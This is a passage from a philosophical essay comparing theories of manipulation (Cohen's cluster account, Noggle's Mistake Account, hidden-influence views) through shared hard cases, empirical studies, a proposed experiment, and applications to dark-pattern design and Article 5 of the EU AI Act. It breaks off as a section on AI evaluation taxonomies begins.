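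There he describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. For example, a host might ask a shy guest to help in the kitchen so that he has something to do and talks more easily. Explaining to the guest that he has no reason to be shy would only embarrass him. Cohen argues that something so indispensable to a good human life cannot plausibly be bad in itself. He calls the underlying view "metaethical humanism", which holds that we need to understand human nature to determine whether something is morally good or bad.

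Something indispensable can still be bad in itself. A dentist's drill, for example, is painful even when it is necessary. But patients would gladly swap the drill for a painless treatment, whereas few guests would want their host to reason with them instead. This difference is a good reply on Cohen's behalf, and it suggests that the host has done nothing even slightly wrong.

The machine metaphor makes the conclusion more surprising, because treating people like machines sounds disrespectful. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen denies that mechanification involves the disrespect of treating someone as an object. He argues that manipulation can even be essential to politeness and protecting people's privacy. For example, someone might tactfully steer a dinner conversation away from a guest's divorce without telling the other guests why. A reader could admire this tact but doubt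 that it is manipulation.

Noggle makes a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia. He accepts that a morally neutral definition can be useful, for instance in the scientific study of behaviour, but observes that people who call an influence manipulation usually mean to criticize it. Anyone who heard that the host had manipulated his guest would expect a complaint. A neutral definition would also leave open why the wrongful cases are wrong.

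"Typically" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either "in most cases" or "in standard examples". Most thefts may be of pens and paper from offices, but a standard example of theft is more like a burglary. On Cohen's theory, the standard examples of manipulation meet most of the ten criteria. The influencer exploits a weakness of the target's, conceals what he is doing, uses her as a pawn and leaves her worse off. Examples like these are usually bad, so manipulation could be typically bad in the second sense even if most cases of it are harmless.

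Whether manipulation is harmless most of the time depends on whether the host, the tactful dinner guest and the smile on the stairs count as examples of it. Someone who doesn't see them as manipulation will find far fewer harmless cases than Cohen does. Since Cohen leaves the boundary to perception, he cannot easily argue that such a person has drawn it in the wrong place.

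## How the rival accounts judge the same hard cases

Theorists usually test their theories of manipulation on examples they picked themselves. The hidden-influence view, the Mistake Account, the plain disjunction "trickery or pressure", and Cohen's cluster account are easier to compare when applied to the same eight cases.

- A surgeon believes that an operation would be best for her patient. She tells him that 90% of patients survive it and leaves out the 10% who die.
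- An applicant who normally wears old jumpers puts on a good suit for a job interview.
- A cigarette packet carries a picture of a diseased lung. The smoker who looks at it already knows the risks.
- A man praises a colleague at every opportunity, because praise makes her go to great lengths to help him. He means every compliment.
- Someone who isn't in a hurry asks to go first at the photocopier "because I have to make some copies".
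- Cohen's grumpy man knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by "No clue!" to avoid a conversation.
- A rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for the shoes you are wearing. For comparison, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand them over.
- A driver has knocked down a cyclist and fled. Every evening his wife openly reminds him of the cyclist's injuries, until he goes to the police.

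The table gives the verdicts, with a separate row for the gang member's threat. In the last column, the verdicts on the surgeon and the picture come from applying Cohen's criteria, and the others follow his own judgments.

| Case | Hidden influence | Mistake Account | Trickery or pressure | Cluster account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's 90% | Yes | Depends on the patient | Depends on the patient | Borderline |
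| Interview suit | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Normally not |
| Anti-smoking picture | No | No, if the fear fits | No, if the fear fits | Probably not |
| Sincere flattery | Only if she misses its purpose | Yes, if she does too much in return | Yes, if she does too much in return | Yes |
| Photocopier request | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Grumpy man's lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Million for the shoes | No | No | No | Yes |
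| Threat of a beating | No | No | No | No |
| Guilt over a serious wrong | No | No | Disputed | Usually not |

### The disputed verdicts

The surgeon's influence is hidden, because the patient would need to know some psychology to realize that her choice of figure affects him. Some people defend this sort of nudge, a subtle and non-coercive influence on a choice, by pointing out that it is unavoidable. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse Jones when he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door.

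On the Mistake Account, the surgeon corrects a mistake if the patient would otherwise have refused out of an exaggerated fear of the 10%, but causes one if the 90% makes him so hopeful that he ignores a real danger. The disjunctive account gives the same answer, since the case involves no pressure. On the cluster account, the case is borderline because the surgeon's method is not transparent and partly bypasses the patient's judgment, but she acts for his sake.

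The interview suit is the reverse case, since the influence is hardly hidden but does involve a small mistake. Interviewers know that applicants dress up, yet the suit still creates an unearned good impression. Taken literally, both accounts that include trickery therefore count the suit as manipulation. Cohen can appeal to convention, and he observes that wearing whatever one liked to an interview could even be disrespectful.

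Flattery is a problem for the hidden-influence view because it can work on people who see through it. Cohen describes Dan, who feels lazy and tells John that a maths problem is too difficult for him but that John could surely solve it in no time. John knows that he is vain about his ability but solves the problem anyway. Belohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator but thinks that the manipulator cannot be fully explicit about his intentions. Cohen replies that manipulators sometimes can be. There is growing evidence that placebo pills work even when doctors tell patients that they are placebos.

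Belohrad also suggests that influence which succeeds in the open is really coercion. Cohen objects that this would excuse too many people. For example, a man who cheated on his wife could defend himself by saying that the other woman had openly seduced him.

According to Cohen, research shows that the empty reason at the photocopier works as well as a real one, such as being in a rush. The person in front hears every word and could easily notice that everyone in the queue has to make copies, but she probably doesn't know that an empty reason can sway her. The definition does not settle which of these facts determines whether the influence is hidden.

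On the Mistake Account, she seems to go wrong by treating the sentence as a reason. But perhaps she has a habit of giving way to anyone who asks politely and offers some explanation, which saves her from arguing over five pages. Cohen similarly defends cafeteria customers who take the salad at eye level, arguing that people with limited time and attention do nothing substandard by relying on what is most noticeable. If her habit is equally sensible, she makes no mistake, and Cohen has another counterexample to Noggle. If it isn't, Cohen needs to explain how she differs from the cafeteria customers.

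Cohen disagrees with the other three accounts about the grumpy man. They count his lie as manipulation because the passer-by unknowingly acquires a false belief. Cohen does not, because the lie requires no insight into the passer-by's mind. He adds a weaker argument, that if all our examples were like this one, we would never have needed the concept of manipulation, because "lying" would have been enough. Even if that is true, it does not show that the lie is not manipulation. If poodles were the only dogs, we might have no separate word for dogs, but poodles would still be dogs.

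Cohen is also alone in counting the million-dollar offer as manipulation. Selling a pair of shoes for a million dollars would not be a mistake, and refusing would leave you no worse off. A missed opportunity is a loss in some sense, but if that were enough to count as pressure, every generous salary offer would be pressure too. Cohen seems to be responding to the rich man's wish to toy with you. If a collector made the same offer because he badly wanted the shoes, few people would call it manipulative, however hard it was to refuse.

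Cohen uses the shoes example to argue against the idea that coercion is simply stronger pressure than manipulation. You might find the offer of a million harder to resist than the threat, yet only the threat is coercive and would normally invalidate your consent. The argument requires only that an offer can be harder to resist than a threat without being coercive, so a reader can reject Cohen's verdict that this offer is manipulative and still accept his conclusion.

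In the last case, the driver has good reason to feel guilty, so his wife does not trick him, and going to the police is not a mistake. It is harder to say whether she pressures him. He can end the nightly reproaches only by giving in, which makes them look like a penalty for refusing. But she could say that she is only reminding him of what he did, and that his discomfort comes from the deed. Cohen agrees with Noggle that making people feel guilty about real wrongs is not usually manipulative, but he thinks it can be if someone rubs it in. Norms govern who may rebuke whom, in what words and for how long. A wife may have more right to raise the matter every evening than a neighbour who enjoys the driver's discomfort.

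The Mistake Account and the disjunctive account clearly disagree only about this last case, because hardly any of the eight cases involve pressure short of coercion. A larger set with more cases like the camping trip would distinguish the two accounts better.

### Fitting a verdict and explaining it

Cohen's account fits his own judgments, but this is weak evidence for it. He used the photocopier, grumpy man and shoes cases to argue against rival views, so it would be surprising if his own theory failed on them.

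A more general problem is that a list of criteria without a rule for combining them may rule out very little. The table has nine rows, so if every answer were a plain yes or no, there would be 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns of verdicts. Once the facts of each case and the meaning of "hidden" are settled, the hidden-influence view allows only one of them. A list of ten criteria could allow all 512, as long as every case meets some of the criteria and no two cases meet exactly the same ones. Matching what people say about all nine cases would therefore support the hidden-influence view much more than the bare list, which could hardly fail to match.

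A cluster theorist can make the account less permissive by adopting the rule that if an act is manipulation, any act that meets the same criteria and at least one more is manipulation too. Anyone who thinks that sincere flattery is manipulation when the flatterer wants a favour for a friend would then have to say the same when he wants it for himself, other things being equal. Five yes-or-no criteria give 32 profiles, which can be divided into manipulation and everything else in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways. Only 7,581 of these divisions fit the rule. Cohen does not state this rule, and he might resist it because he thinks the criteria interact. But it shows that a cluster account can rule out some divisions without making any single criterion necessary.

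Unified accounts can become too permissive as well. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk considers a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about it. He regards this as manipulation, but the voters seem to reason well. A trickery theorist could say that the voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk objects that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to violate a norm against being manipulated. The theorist could instead say that the politician breaks a norm of honesty, but the theory would then combine norms for targets with norms for influencers, which Klenk considers ad hoc. Each new norm would help the theory fit another case but move it further from its original idea that manipulators lead people astray.

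We can test whether a theory explains a verdict by asking what would change the verdict. Suppose the grumpy man's brother owns a shop at the other end of the street. The man guesses that the passer-by is too polite to ask twice and will wander into the shop if nobody directs him to the market, so he says "No clue!" The words and the false belief are the same, but he now uses his insight into the passer-by to carry out a plan. Cohen's criteria imply that this is closer to manipulation, which seems right, so they do more than record his verdict on the original case.

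A cluster theorist can explain why the surgeon's case is borderline by describing what would change the verdict. It would be a clearer case of manipulation if the hospital paid her for each operation, and it would stop looking like manipulation if she gave both figures and explained how each tends to affect people. Saying only that the verdict depends on how one looks at the case would explain nothing. But the criteria show only which changes bring an act closer to manipulation, not how much change is enough. Cohen leaves that to perception. A Mistake theorist faces a similar limit, since nobody can say exactly how hopeful a patient should be about a 90% chance of survival.

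### Revising the verdicts

A unified theorist can revise some common judgments rather than match them all. Botanists count bananas but not strawberries as berries, because their definition depends on how a fruit develops from the flower. A Mistake theorist could likewise say that the grumpy man does manipulate the passer-by and the rich man does not manipulate you, and that we should correct our use of the word.

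The pluralist can reply that this gives up the ordinary concept. Botanists needed a term for their own purposes and did not discover that cooks were wrong about strawberries. Most philosophers of manipulation want to understand a word that people already use in quarrels and complaints. Cohen, citing Noggle, describes agreement with common usage as an important aim of a theory, though one among others. If Noggle shares this aim, he can't dismiss a firm and widespread judgment merely because his theory conflicts with it.

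How much this reply matters depends on which judgments the theorist revises. The Mistake Account could classify the grumpy man as a manipulator with little loss of plausibility, since many people probably have no firm view about him. The hidden-influence view requires a much larger revision because it excludes standard examples such as open nagging, and a theory that excludes those seems to describe something other than manipulation.

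Pluralists also revise common usage. Cohen counts setting an alarm clock fast and greeting a landlord cheerfully as manipulation, which would surprise many people. He hopes only that readers will share the great majority of his judgments. Neither side can tell from its own intuitions how widely other people share them.

### What people call manipulative

Psychologists have begun to collect ordinary judgments of manipulation, though usually for other purposes. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* (2025) reports a study in which 961 people living in 27 countries described a time they suspected someone had manipulated them unconsciously. They then rated, among other things, how aware they had been and how freely they had chosen. Because the question was specifically about unconscious manipulation, the answers can't show whether people think all manipulation must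 be hidden.

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked about covertness more directly. They listed 42 techniques for influencing someone in conversation and had 164 people in the UK rate them for covertness, freedom of choice, apparent effectiveness and potential harm, as well as for how persuasive, manipulative or coercive they were. Participants tended to see the persuasive techniques as covert and low in harm, and the manipulative or coercive ones as overt and high in harm. Muir and colleagues had expected people to see the manipulative and coercive techniques as the most covert. Opinions varied considerably, and some techniques fitted both groups.

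This is evidence against the idea that people use "manipulative" to mean "hidden". Friendliness and humour can conceal a speaker's aim better than a guilt trip does. But manipulative and coercive techniques ended up in one group, and threats may have made that group look more overt than manipulation alone would have. Participants also read a description of each technique, which makes a trick easier to notice. Finally, the study did not vary covertness while keeping everything else the same, so it can't show how much covertness contributes to a judgment of manipulation.

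*The honesty behind tears* reports an experiment in which participants judged people who appeared with or without tears, in situations that did or did not suggest manipulation. The situations that suggested manipulation raised ratings of how manipulative a person seemed by 0.42 standard deviations. The table shows the average ratings.

| Situation | Without tears | With tears | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
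| Not manipulative | 3.40 | 3.58 | 0.18 |
| Manipulative | 3.99 | 4.44 | 0.45 |

Tears made two and a half times as much difference in the manipulative situations. Cohen would expect this kind of interaction between features, but a unified theorist can explain it equally well. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, tears may be stronger evidence of that intention when the person has something to gain from crying. Participants would then be using several clues to detect one feature.

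Respondents in *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* imagined that someone had influenced their vote for mayor, or that a smartphone app had influenced them to eat more healthily. Each person read one version, and the versions differed in whether the influence was rational and whether the respondent had authorized it beforehand. Respondents judged rational influences less undue than arational ones. This fits the common view that manipulation bypasses reason, but they rated how "undue" the influence was, not how manipulative, and some influences, such as an open bribe to a voter, would be undue without being manipulative.

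Dekker's (2024) master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, came closest to comparing philosophical theories. In it, 100 Dutch respondents judged an invented campaign that used social norms to change people's energy use. The campaign came from either the government or an energy supplier, and it either gave reasons for its goal or did not. Respondents rated how far it bypassed their reason, how covert it was, whether it tricked them and whether its makers seemed indifferent to giving them reasons. The ratings for bypassing reason and for indifference predicted how manipulative people found the campaign, while those for covertness and trickery did not.

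This seems to support Klenk, who makes indifference to reasons central to manipulation and was one of the thesis's supervisors, but leaving out the reasons made the campaign seem more indifferent and more covert without making it seem more manipulative. If indifference made people see manipulation, the manipulation ratings should have risen at least a little. The study may have been too small to detect a rise. With 50 people in each of two groups, a study has only slightly better than even odds of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, the size of the effect of context in the research on tears. Dekker also notes that the respondents were a highly educated convenience sample. When they described manipulation in their own words, they often mentioned trickery and covertness, though neither had predicted their ratings.

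None of these experiments tests the view that manipulation depends on a cluster of criteria against the view that it has a single necessary feature. Nearly all the evidence consists of averages and correlations, which can show that a feature matters but not that manipulation is impossible without it.

### An experiment that could separate the theories

A factorial experiment, which presents every combination of a set of features, would be a better test. Suppose a woman wants her brother to sell a cottage that they inherited together. The story could vary in five ways:

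- He does or does not realize how she is influencing him.
- He does or does not make a mistake, such as believing something false or giving in against his own judgment.
- She does or does not make refusal costly for him.
- She acts for her own sake or for his.
- The sale does or does not leave him worse off.

This gives 32 versions. In the version with none of the features, she openly gives him accurate reasons to make a sale that will benefit him, and nobody should call this manipulation. The theories make different predictions about the rest.

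| Theory | Versions that count as manipulation |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The 16 in which he does not realize how she influences him |
| Mistake Account | The 16 in which he makes a mistake |
| Trickery or pressure | The 24 with a mistake, a cost of refusing, or both |
| Threshold cluster (three of five) | The 16 with at least three features |
| Open cluster | No fixed set, but extra features should generally attract more yes answers |

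Three of the theories each classify 16 versions as manipulation, but not the same 16. For example, the hidden-influence view and the threshold cluster classify ten versions differently. In five of these, the influence is hidden but at most one other feature is present. In the other five, the influence is open but at least three other features are present.

The most informative versions are the five that lack exactly one feature, which have the same pattern as Bambrough's five objects. If mistakes are necessary for manipulation, the version that lacks only a mistake should get about as few yes answers as plain advice, even though it has the other four features. If manipulation is a cluster concept, most people should answer yes to all five. The versions with only a mistake or only a cost of refusing would test the disjunctive account, which implies that either feature is sufficient.

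Each participant would have to judge all 32 versions, because averages across people can be misleading. Suppose half the population judges whether an act is manipulative solely by whether it involves a mistake, and the other half solely by whether it involves pressure. Then 50% would call an act manipulative if it involved only a mistake, 50% if it involved only pressure, and 100% if it involved both. These averages would look like evidence of a cluster concept with two criteria, even though each person uses only one. That kind of disagreement, which only the pattern of each person's answers could reveal, would support D'Ambrosio's suggestion that several concepts share one word.

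With 300 participants, each version would get 300 answers, 9,600 in total, and its percentage of yes answers would have a margin of error of at most about six points. The researchers should vary the story as well as the features, so that the results do not depend on how people react to a story about a cottage. They should also ask participants whether they noticed each feature, because readers who learn that the woman acts for her own sake may assume that she is hiding something even when the story says she is open.

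Asking the same people again a week later would help separate vagueness from disagreement. If one person firmly says yes both times and another firmly says no, they probably draw the boundary in different places. If many people change their answers about the same mixed versions but not about plain advice, those combinations are probably unclear to the people judging them, as Ackerman's idea of combinatorial vagueness would predict.

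Even if none of the five features is necessary, a sixth might be. The researchers could ask a separate group, without mentioning manipulation, whether the woman cares if her brother has good reasons to sell and whether she operates him like a machine. If the answers to one of these questions closely matched the original group's verdicts on all 32 versions, people might have a unified concept of manipulation after all. A match on the reasons question would favour Klenk's theory, and a match on the machine question would suggest that Cohen's metaphor works as a definition.

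## Working without a definition in ethics, design and law, 2021 to 2026

A good experiment could take years to settle what people mean by manipulation, but hospitals, designers and legislators have to decide now which kinds of influence to allow. Some writers think they can do this without a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "pragmatic" non-definitionalists, unlike the "principled" ones, such as Ackerman and Cohen, who argue that no definition is possible. A pragmatist can accept that all manipulation has a common feature. Even if Noggle is right that all manipulation works by inducing mistakes, a hospital could write good rules about consent without knowing this. So the success of the pragmatic approach would not be evidence for pluralism, though it would make the lack of a common feature matter less in practice.

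Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, borrow a comparison with mountains from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell. Nobody can say exactly where a hill becomes a mountain, but geologists still study mountains and climbers still climb them. A government that wanted to protect mountains could protect all land above 600 metres. Manipulation has no single scale like height, so a lawmaker who is unsure which combinations of features count cannot settle the question by picking a number.

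### Starting from the complaint

*Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk 2022) summarizes Anne Barnhill's 2022 chapter on online manipulation, in which she warns philosophers not to get bogged down in definitions. When people call an influence manipulative, she proposes instead to look for the "specific feature(s) of the influence that sparks the charge" and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

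Barnhill's approach suits an experiment that Facebook ran in 2012. According to Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025), the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, so that some saw fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts also wrote fewer. The study caused widespread alarm. Deciding whether it was manipulation would require choosing a theory. On the hidden-influence view, it probably was, while on the Mistake Account one would first have to settle whether the altered moods were faulty. Barnhill's approach is to examine the complaints without choosing a theory. The complaints are that Facebook experimented on people without asking them, influenced their moods without their noticing, and may have made some of them unhappy. They call for different remedies, since asking permission would meet the complaint about consent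 but would not prevent the unhappiness.

However, people may never complain about an influence they don't notice. Few patients would object to hearing a survival rate instead of a fatality rate unless someone told them that which rate they hear makes a difference.

Features that are harmless separately can also be objectionable together. Suppose a charity learns that a man's wife has died of cancer and writes to him in the week of the funeral with a truthful account of its work for cancer patients. Charities may read death notices, send appeals and describe their work, but many people would object to this letter. Barnhill's wording allows for several features at once, but someone still has to work out which combinations matter. Cohen's interacting criteria raised the same difficulty.

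### Gibert's argument from rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues against what she calls the Reasoning View, on which manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. If this view were correct, the ethics of manipulation would need an account of how manipulation affects reasoning. In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer (2024) reconstructs Gibert's argument in order to criticize it.

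1. The wrong cannot lie in non-rational influence as such. Nobody has drawn a convincing line between rational and non-rational influence, and most attempts would condemn far too much.
2. If the wrong instead lies in making people reason worse, then every influence that does so should be wrong unless something excuses it.
3. Some influences make people reason worse without wronging them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until he takes foolish risks. A police negotiator exploits a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender, and nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.
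4. Other influences in the same settings are wrong. A business negotiator may play on her opponent's ego, but she may not dredge up sensitive information to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Both tactics worsen his reasoning, so something else must explain the difference.
5. The best explanation is that only the second tactic infringes another right of his. Manipulation is therefore wrong if, only if and because it influences people's practical reasoning, other than by giving them further reasons, "in a way that infringes one or more of their other rights".

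Gibert calls this the Reductive View. If it is correct, we can ask what rights customers have against interference without first deciding whether the saleswoman manipulates her customer.

Parmer doubts the examples in the third step. Rugby referees can penalize players who fake injuries, and American lawyers have duties of candour that forbid some of the tricks people expect of them. He also argues that a permissible act may still belong to a type that is wrong by default. Knocking someone out is normally wrong, even though the rules of boxing create an exception for people who take part. The conventions of competition might create a similar exception for taunts and bluffs.

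Gibert anticipated this reply. She argues that if negotiators gave up a right against having their reasoning made worse, then every way of making it worse would be permissible, including the use of shameful secrets. Parmer answers that people often give up one right and keep others, as when someone lets a guest into his house without allowing the guest to break down the door. Likewise, the shamed negotiator can no longer complain that his opponent manipulated him, but he can complain that she violated his privacy.

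This answer shows that Gibert's cases are compatible with a general right against manipulation, but not that such a right exists, because the right to privacy explains the verdict on both views. A better test would be a case where the influence seems wrong and no other right is involved.

Parmer discusses a case that Gibert herself considers. Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who is not tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that he has no chance. Gibert argues that this is wrong because it violates a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this explanation is ad hoc, since Gibert has no general theory of which rights people have. The objection seems a little harsh, because most people accepted a right of this kind long before anyone needed it to defend the Reductive View.

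Pressure is a harder case for Gibert. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, he does not mislead her, and she has no obvious right to a cheerful companion. Gibert could deny that he wrongs Gretel, or she could say that Gretel has a right to take her turn without Hansel being unpleasant about it. But people are allowed to show honest disappointment at a choice of restaurant, so this right needs limits, and those limits are hard to state without describing what makes some pressure manipulative. This supports Parmer's more general suspicion that debating rights will be no easier than debating definitions, since one of the rights in question may be a right against manipulation.

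Parmer also thinks Gibert should explain why people so often complain of being manipulated if manipulation is never the real ground of their complaint. Gibert could reply that people often describe an influence as manipulation before they have worked out what was wrong with it.

### A legal right with approximate limits

Sunstein, a legal scholar, still defines manipulation, but he doubts that any single definition will cover the whole field, and he offers two quite different accounts in separate chapters of his book. His preferred definitions in the opening chapter are "intended not to be exhaustive but to capture a set of important cases". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, provided it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

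In earlier work, Sunstein called an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" makes this definition approximate too, since a court could not use it to determine how much reflection a toothpaste advertisement has to encourage.

Two cases from the beginning of Sunstein's book illustrate why a legislator might not mind lacking a definition of manipulation. A beach hotel advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees, so guests pay 45% more than the advertised price, before tax. A father urges his adult child to visit by recalling the years he spent raising him and wondering aloud how long he has left to live. A legislature can require hotels to advertise the full price without deciding whether the father is manipulative, and few people would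 want the police to intervene even if he clearly is.

But Sunstein's own account of deception covers an airline that advertises a $199 ticket and leaves out another $100 in fees, which is nearly the same as the hotel's advertisement. Laws against misleading advertising can deal with both. A right against manipulation would add most where nobody has a false belief, as when a company makes a subscription tedious to cancel. An approximate definition helps least in these cases, because it is unclear how tedious is too tedious, and a cautious bank may have good reasons to make customers fill in forms before they close an account. Regulators could set a limit for each industry, such as no more steps to cancel than to sign up, but they would then be relying on that specific rule and using the definition only to decide where to look.

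### Six attributes of dark patterns

Designers have a similar problem with "dark patterns", Harry Brignull's term for interfaces that steer users against their interests. Researchers had collected many examples, mostly from shopping sites and privacy settings, without agreeing on what made them objectionable. In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar reviewed papers that used the term or a similar one, such as "manipulative design pattern". They found no single concern or consistent definition, only "a set of thematically related considerations".

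They describe dark patterns by six attributes. The first four in the table concern the choices an interface offers, and the last two concern information.

| Attribute | Example |
|---|---|
| Asymmetric | "Accept all" is one click, and refusing takes five |
| Covert | A shop adds an overpriced third option so that the second looks like a bargain |
| Restrictive | Customers cannot buy a ticket without agreeing to marketing emails |
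| Disparate treatment | A game makes players who do not pay wait an hour between turns |
| Deceptive | A countdown to the end of a sale restarts when it reaches zero |
| Information hiding | A booking fee appears only on the last page |

If one attribute is enough to make a design a dark pattern, two dark patterns can have no attribute in common. The false countdown deceives people about a deadline but leaves all their options open, whereas the ticket seller restricts their options and hides nothing. The category then resembles a disjunction with six alternatives. But many real websites combine several attributes, which makes the category look more like a family.

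The attributes do not by themselves show that an interface is objectionable. A phone that asks twice before deleting all of someone's photographs makes one choice harder than the other, and a student discount treats groups of customers differently. Mathur and colleagues therefore also set out reasons for concern, including the welfare of individual users, the welfare of society and users' autonomy. Barnhill proceeds similarly, first finding the feature and then asking what is wrong with it.

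*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* also recommends that researchers choose methods to match the concern. A researcher concerned with welfare could measure how much more people spend because of the countdown, while one concerned with autonomy could ask ticket buyers whether they realized what they had agreed to. A design may do well on one measure and badly on the other. Enrolling employees in a pension plan by default, for example, increases saving, but some employees may never notice that they had a choice.

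### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns a list of this kind into law. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) forbid marketing or using AI systems that influence people in certain ways. Each paragraph gives three alternatives and adds conditions that every case must meet.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of | Subliminal techniques; purposefully manipulative techniques; deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age; to disability; to a specific social or economic situation |
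| Effect on behaviour | Aims at or results in a material distortion of behaviour | The same |
| Effect on the decision | Appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken | No separate condition |
| Harm | Causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The same |

Both paragraphs have the form "(A or B or C), and D, and E", and (a) adds one more condition. The alternatives need nothing in common, because D and E, the conditions on behaviour and harm, explain why a single law prohibits them all. Those conditions do not define manipulation, since a navigation system with an outdated map might also change where people drive and cause a serious accident, and nobody would say that it manipulated them.

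Paragraph (a) lists "manipulative" as one of its alternatives, next to "subliminal" and "deceptive", but the Act does not define it. A legislator can avoid defining manipulation by listing tactics, but if the list includes "manipulative techniques", whoever interprets the law has to define the term.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) appeared on 4 February 2025, two days after the AI Act's prohibitions began to apply. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence behaviour, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They contrast these with lawful persuasion, which is open and respects autonomy. Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* that the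 guidelines are non-binding and meant to promote a uniform application of the law. They leave much to judgment, since people who disagree about whether flattery is manipulative are likely to disagree about whether it undermines free choice. The disagreement could be expensive, because the Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also seems to fit trickery better than pressure. Suppose a man pays 20 euros a month for an AI companion app. Whenever he tries to cancel, the app displays pleading messages, and he gives up because they make him feel guilty. He knows that a program generates the messages and why the company wants him to see them. The preamble to the Act allows for techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so his awareness does not exclude the case. But paragraph (a) also requires an impaired ability to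 make an informed decision, and he is well informed. A court might interpret that requirement broadly enough to cover him, or it might decide that this kind of pressure falls outside the paragraph.

Paragraph (b) lacks that condition. If the man is 85 and the app exploits a weakness that comes with his age, the paragraph could apply. If he is 45 and lonely because his wife has just died, his grief would have to count as a "specific social or economic situation". The preamble's examples, extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, are rather different. In either case, the company could argue that 20 euros a month is not significant harm.

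### What justifies an item on the list?

Exploiting a man's age hardly seems worse than exploiting his grief. A legislator might explain the omission of grief by saying that it is harder to prove than age, or that European law already protects people from discrimination based on age and disability. These are sensible reasons about how to administer a law, but they do not show that exploiting grief is acceptable or that it is not manipulation.

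In ethics, a pragmatist can justify including each item on a list of manipulative acts by saying what is wrong with it. Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulation is anything that resembles doing x, y or z, we can judge x, y and z separately and reach different verdicts. They suggest that sulking to get one's way is always bad, while comforting a friend is fine even if it is manipulative. Harm and lost autonomy are the obvious grounds for a bad verdict. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a version of both, arguing that manipulation insults people's dignity, fails to respect their autonomy, and replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives.

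Neither ground covers every case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and the debate about well-meant nudges continues even when everyone agrees that they help. Manipulation also doesn't always reduce autonomy. If Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, Irving might guilt-trip her into keeping to her decision. One could say that he briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long run, which would explain why it would be better if he could help her in some other way.

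The pragmatist can accept either ground as sufficient. The resulting account is again disjunctive, but less puzzling than "trickery or pressure". An engineer may close a bridge because of ice or because of a crack. Each is a good reason to keep cars off, so nobody asks what ice and cracks have in common.

Harm or lost autonomy can show that a practice is objectionable without showing that it is manipulative. Burglary is harmful and imprisonment restricts autonomy, but neither belongs on a list of manipulative tactics. The distinction may not matter to a consumer agency, which can ban hidden fees under any heading. It matters more to a court that has to apply the words "manipulative techniques", or to anyone who wants to know whether a list of manipulative tactics is complete.

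Still, a list with stated grounds gives more guidance than a bare list, because the grounds apply to new cases. Suppose 1,000 subscribers to an online service click "cancel". Half see a plain page, and the other half see photographs of their friends with the caption "They will miss you". The table shows how many have left.

| | Plain page (500 people) | Photographs (500 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
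| Left at once | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Left within a month | 410 | 380 | 30 |

At first the photographs keep about 100 additional people, but a month later the difference is only 30. About 70 people therefore seem to have paid 10 euros each, or 700 euros in total, for another month of something they had already decided to give up. That loss is a reason to add the photographs to a list of objectionable designs, and it does not depend on a theory of manipulation. A regulator who bans the photographs for this reason has the same reason to ban a rival company's twelve-page cancellation form if it delays as many people at the same cost.

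But suppose the second group had instead seen a truthful notice that cancelling would delete their stored files. The figures might be the same if 70 people stayed for a month to copy their files. Nobody should ban that notice. To distinguish it from the photographs, the regulator has to ask whether the page gave people a good reason to stay, which is close to the question Gorin and Renzo ask about manipulation in general. The regulator needs an answer only for cancellation pages, though, so it need not also fit Hansel's sulking.

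## Lists of manipulative tactics in AI evaluation and policy, 2023 to 2026

A regulator can inspect a cancellation page, but a chatbot produces different text for every user. Before releasing one, a developer has to decide what would count as manipulation and then look for it in thousands of replies. Since 2023, AI researchers have mostly done this with taxonomies (organized lists of tactics or mechanisms). Many of these lists come with a general definition of manipulation, so their makers seem to assume that the items have something in common, but it is less clear that the definitions affect the tests.

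### From four dimensions to six mechanisms

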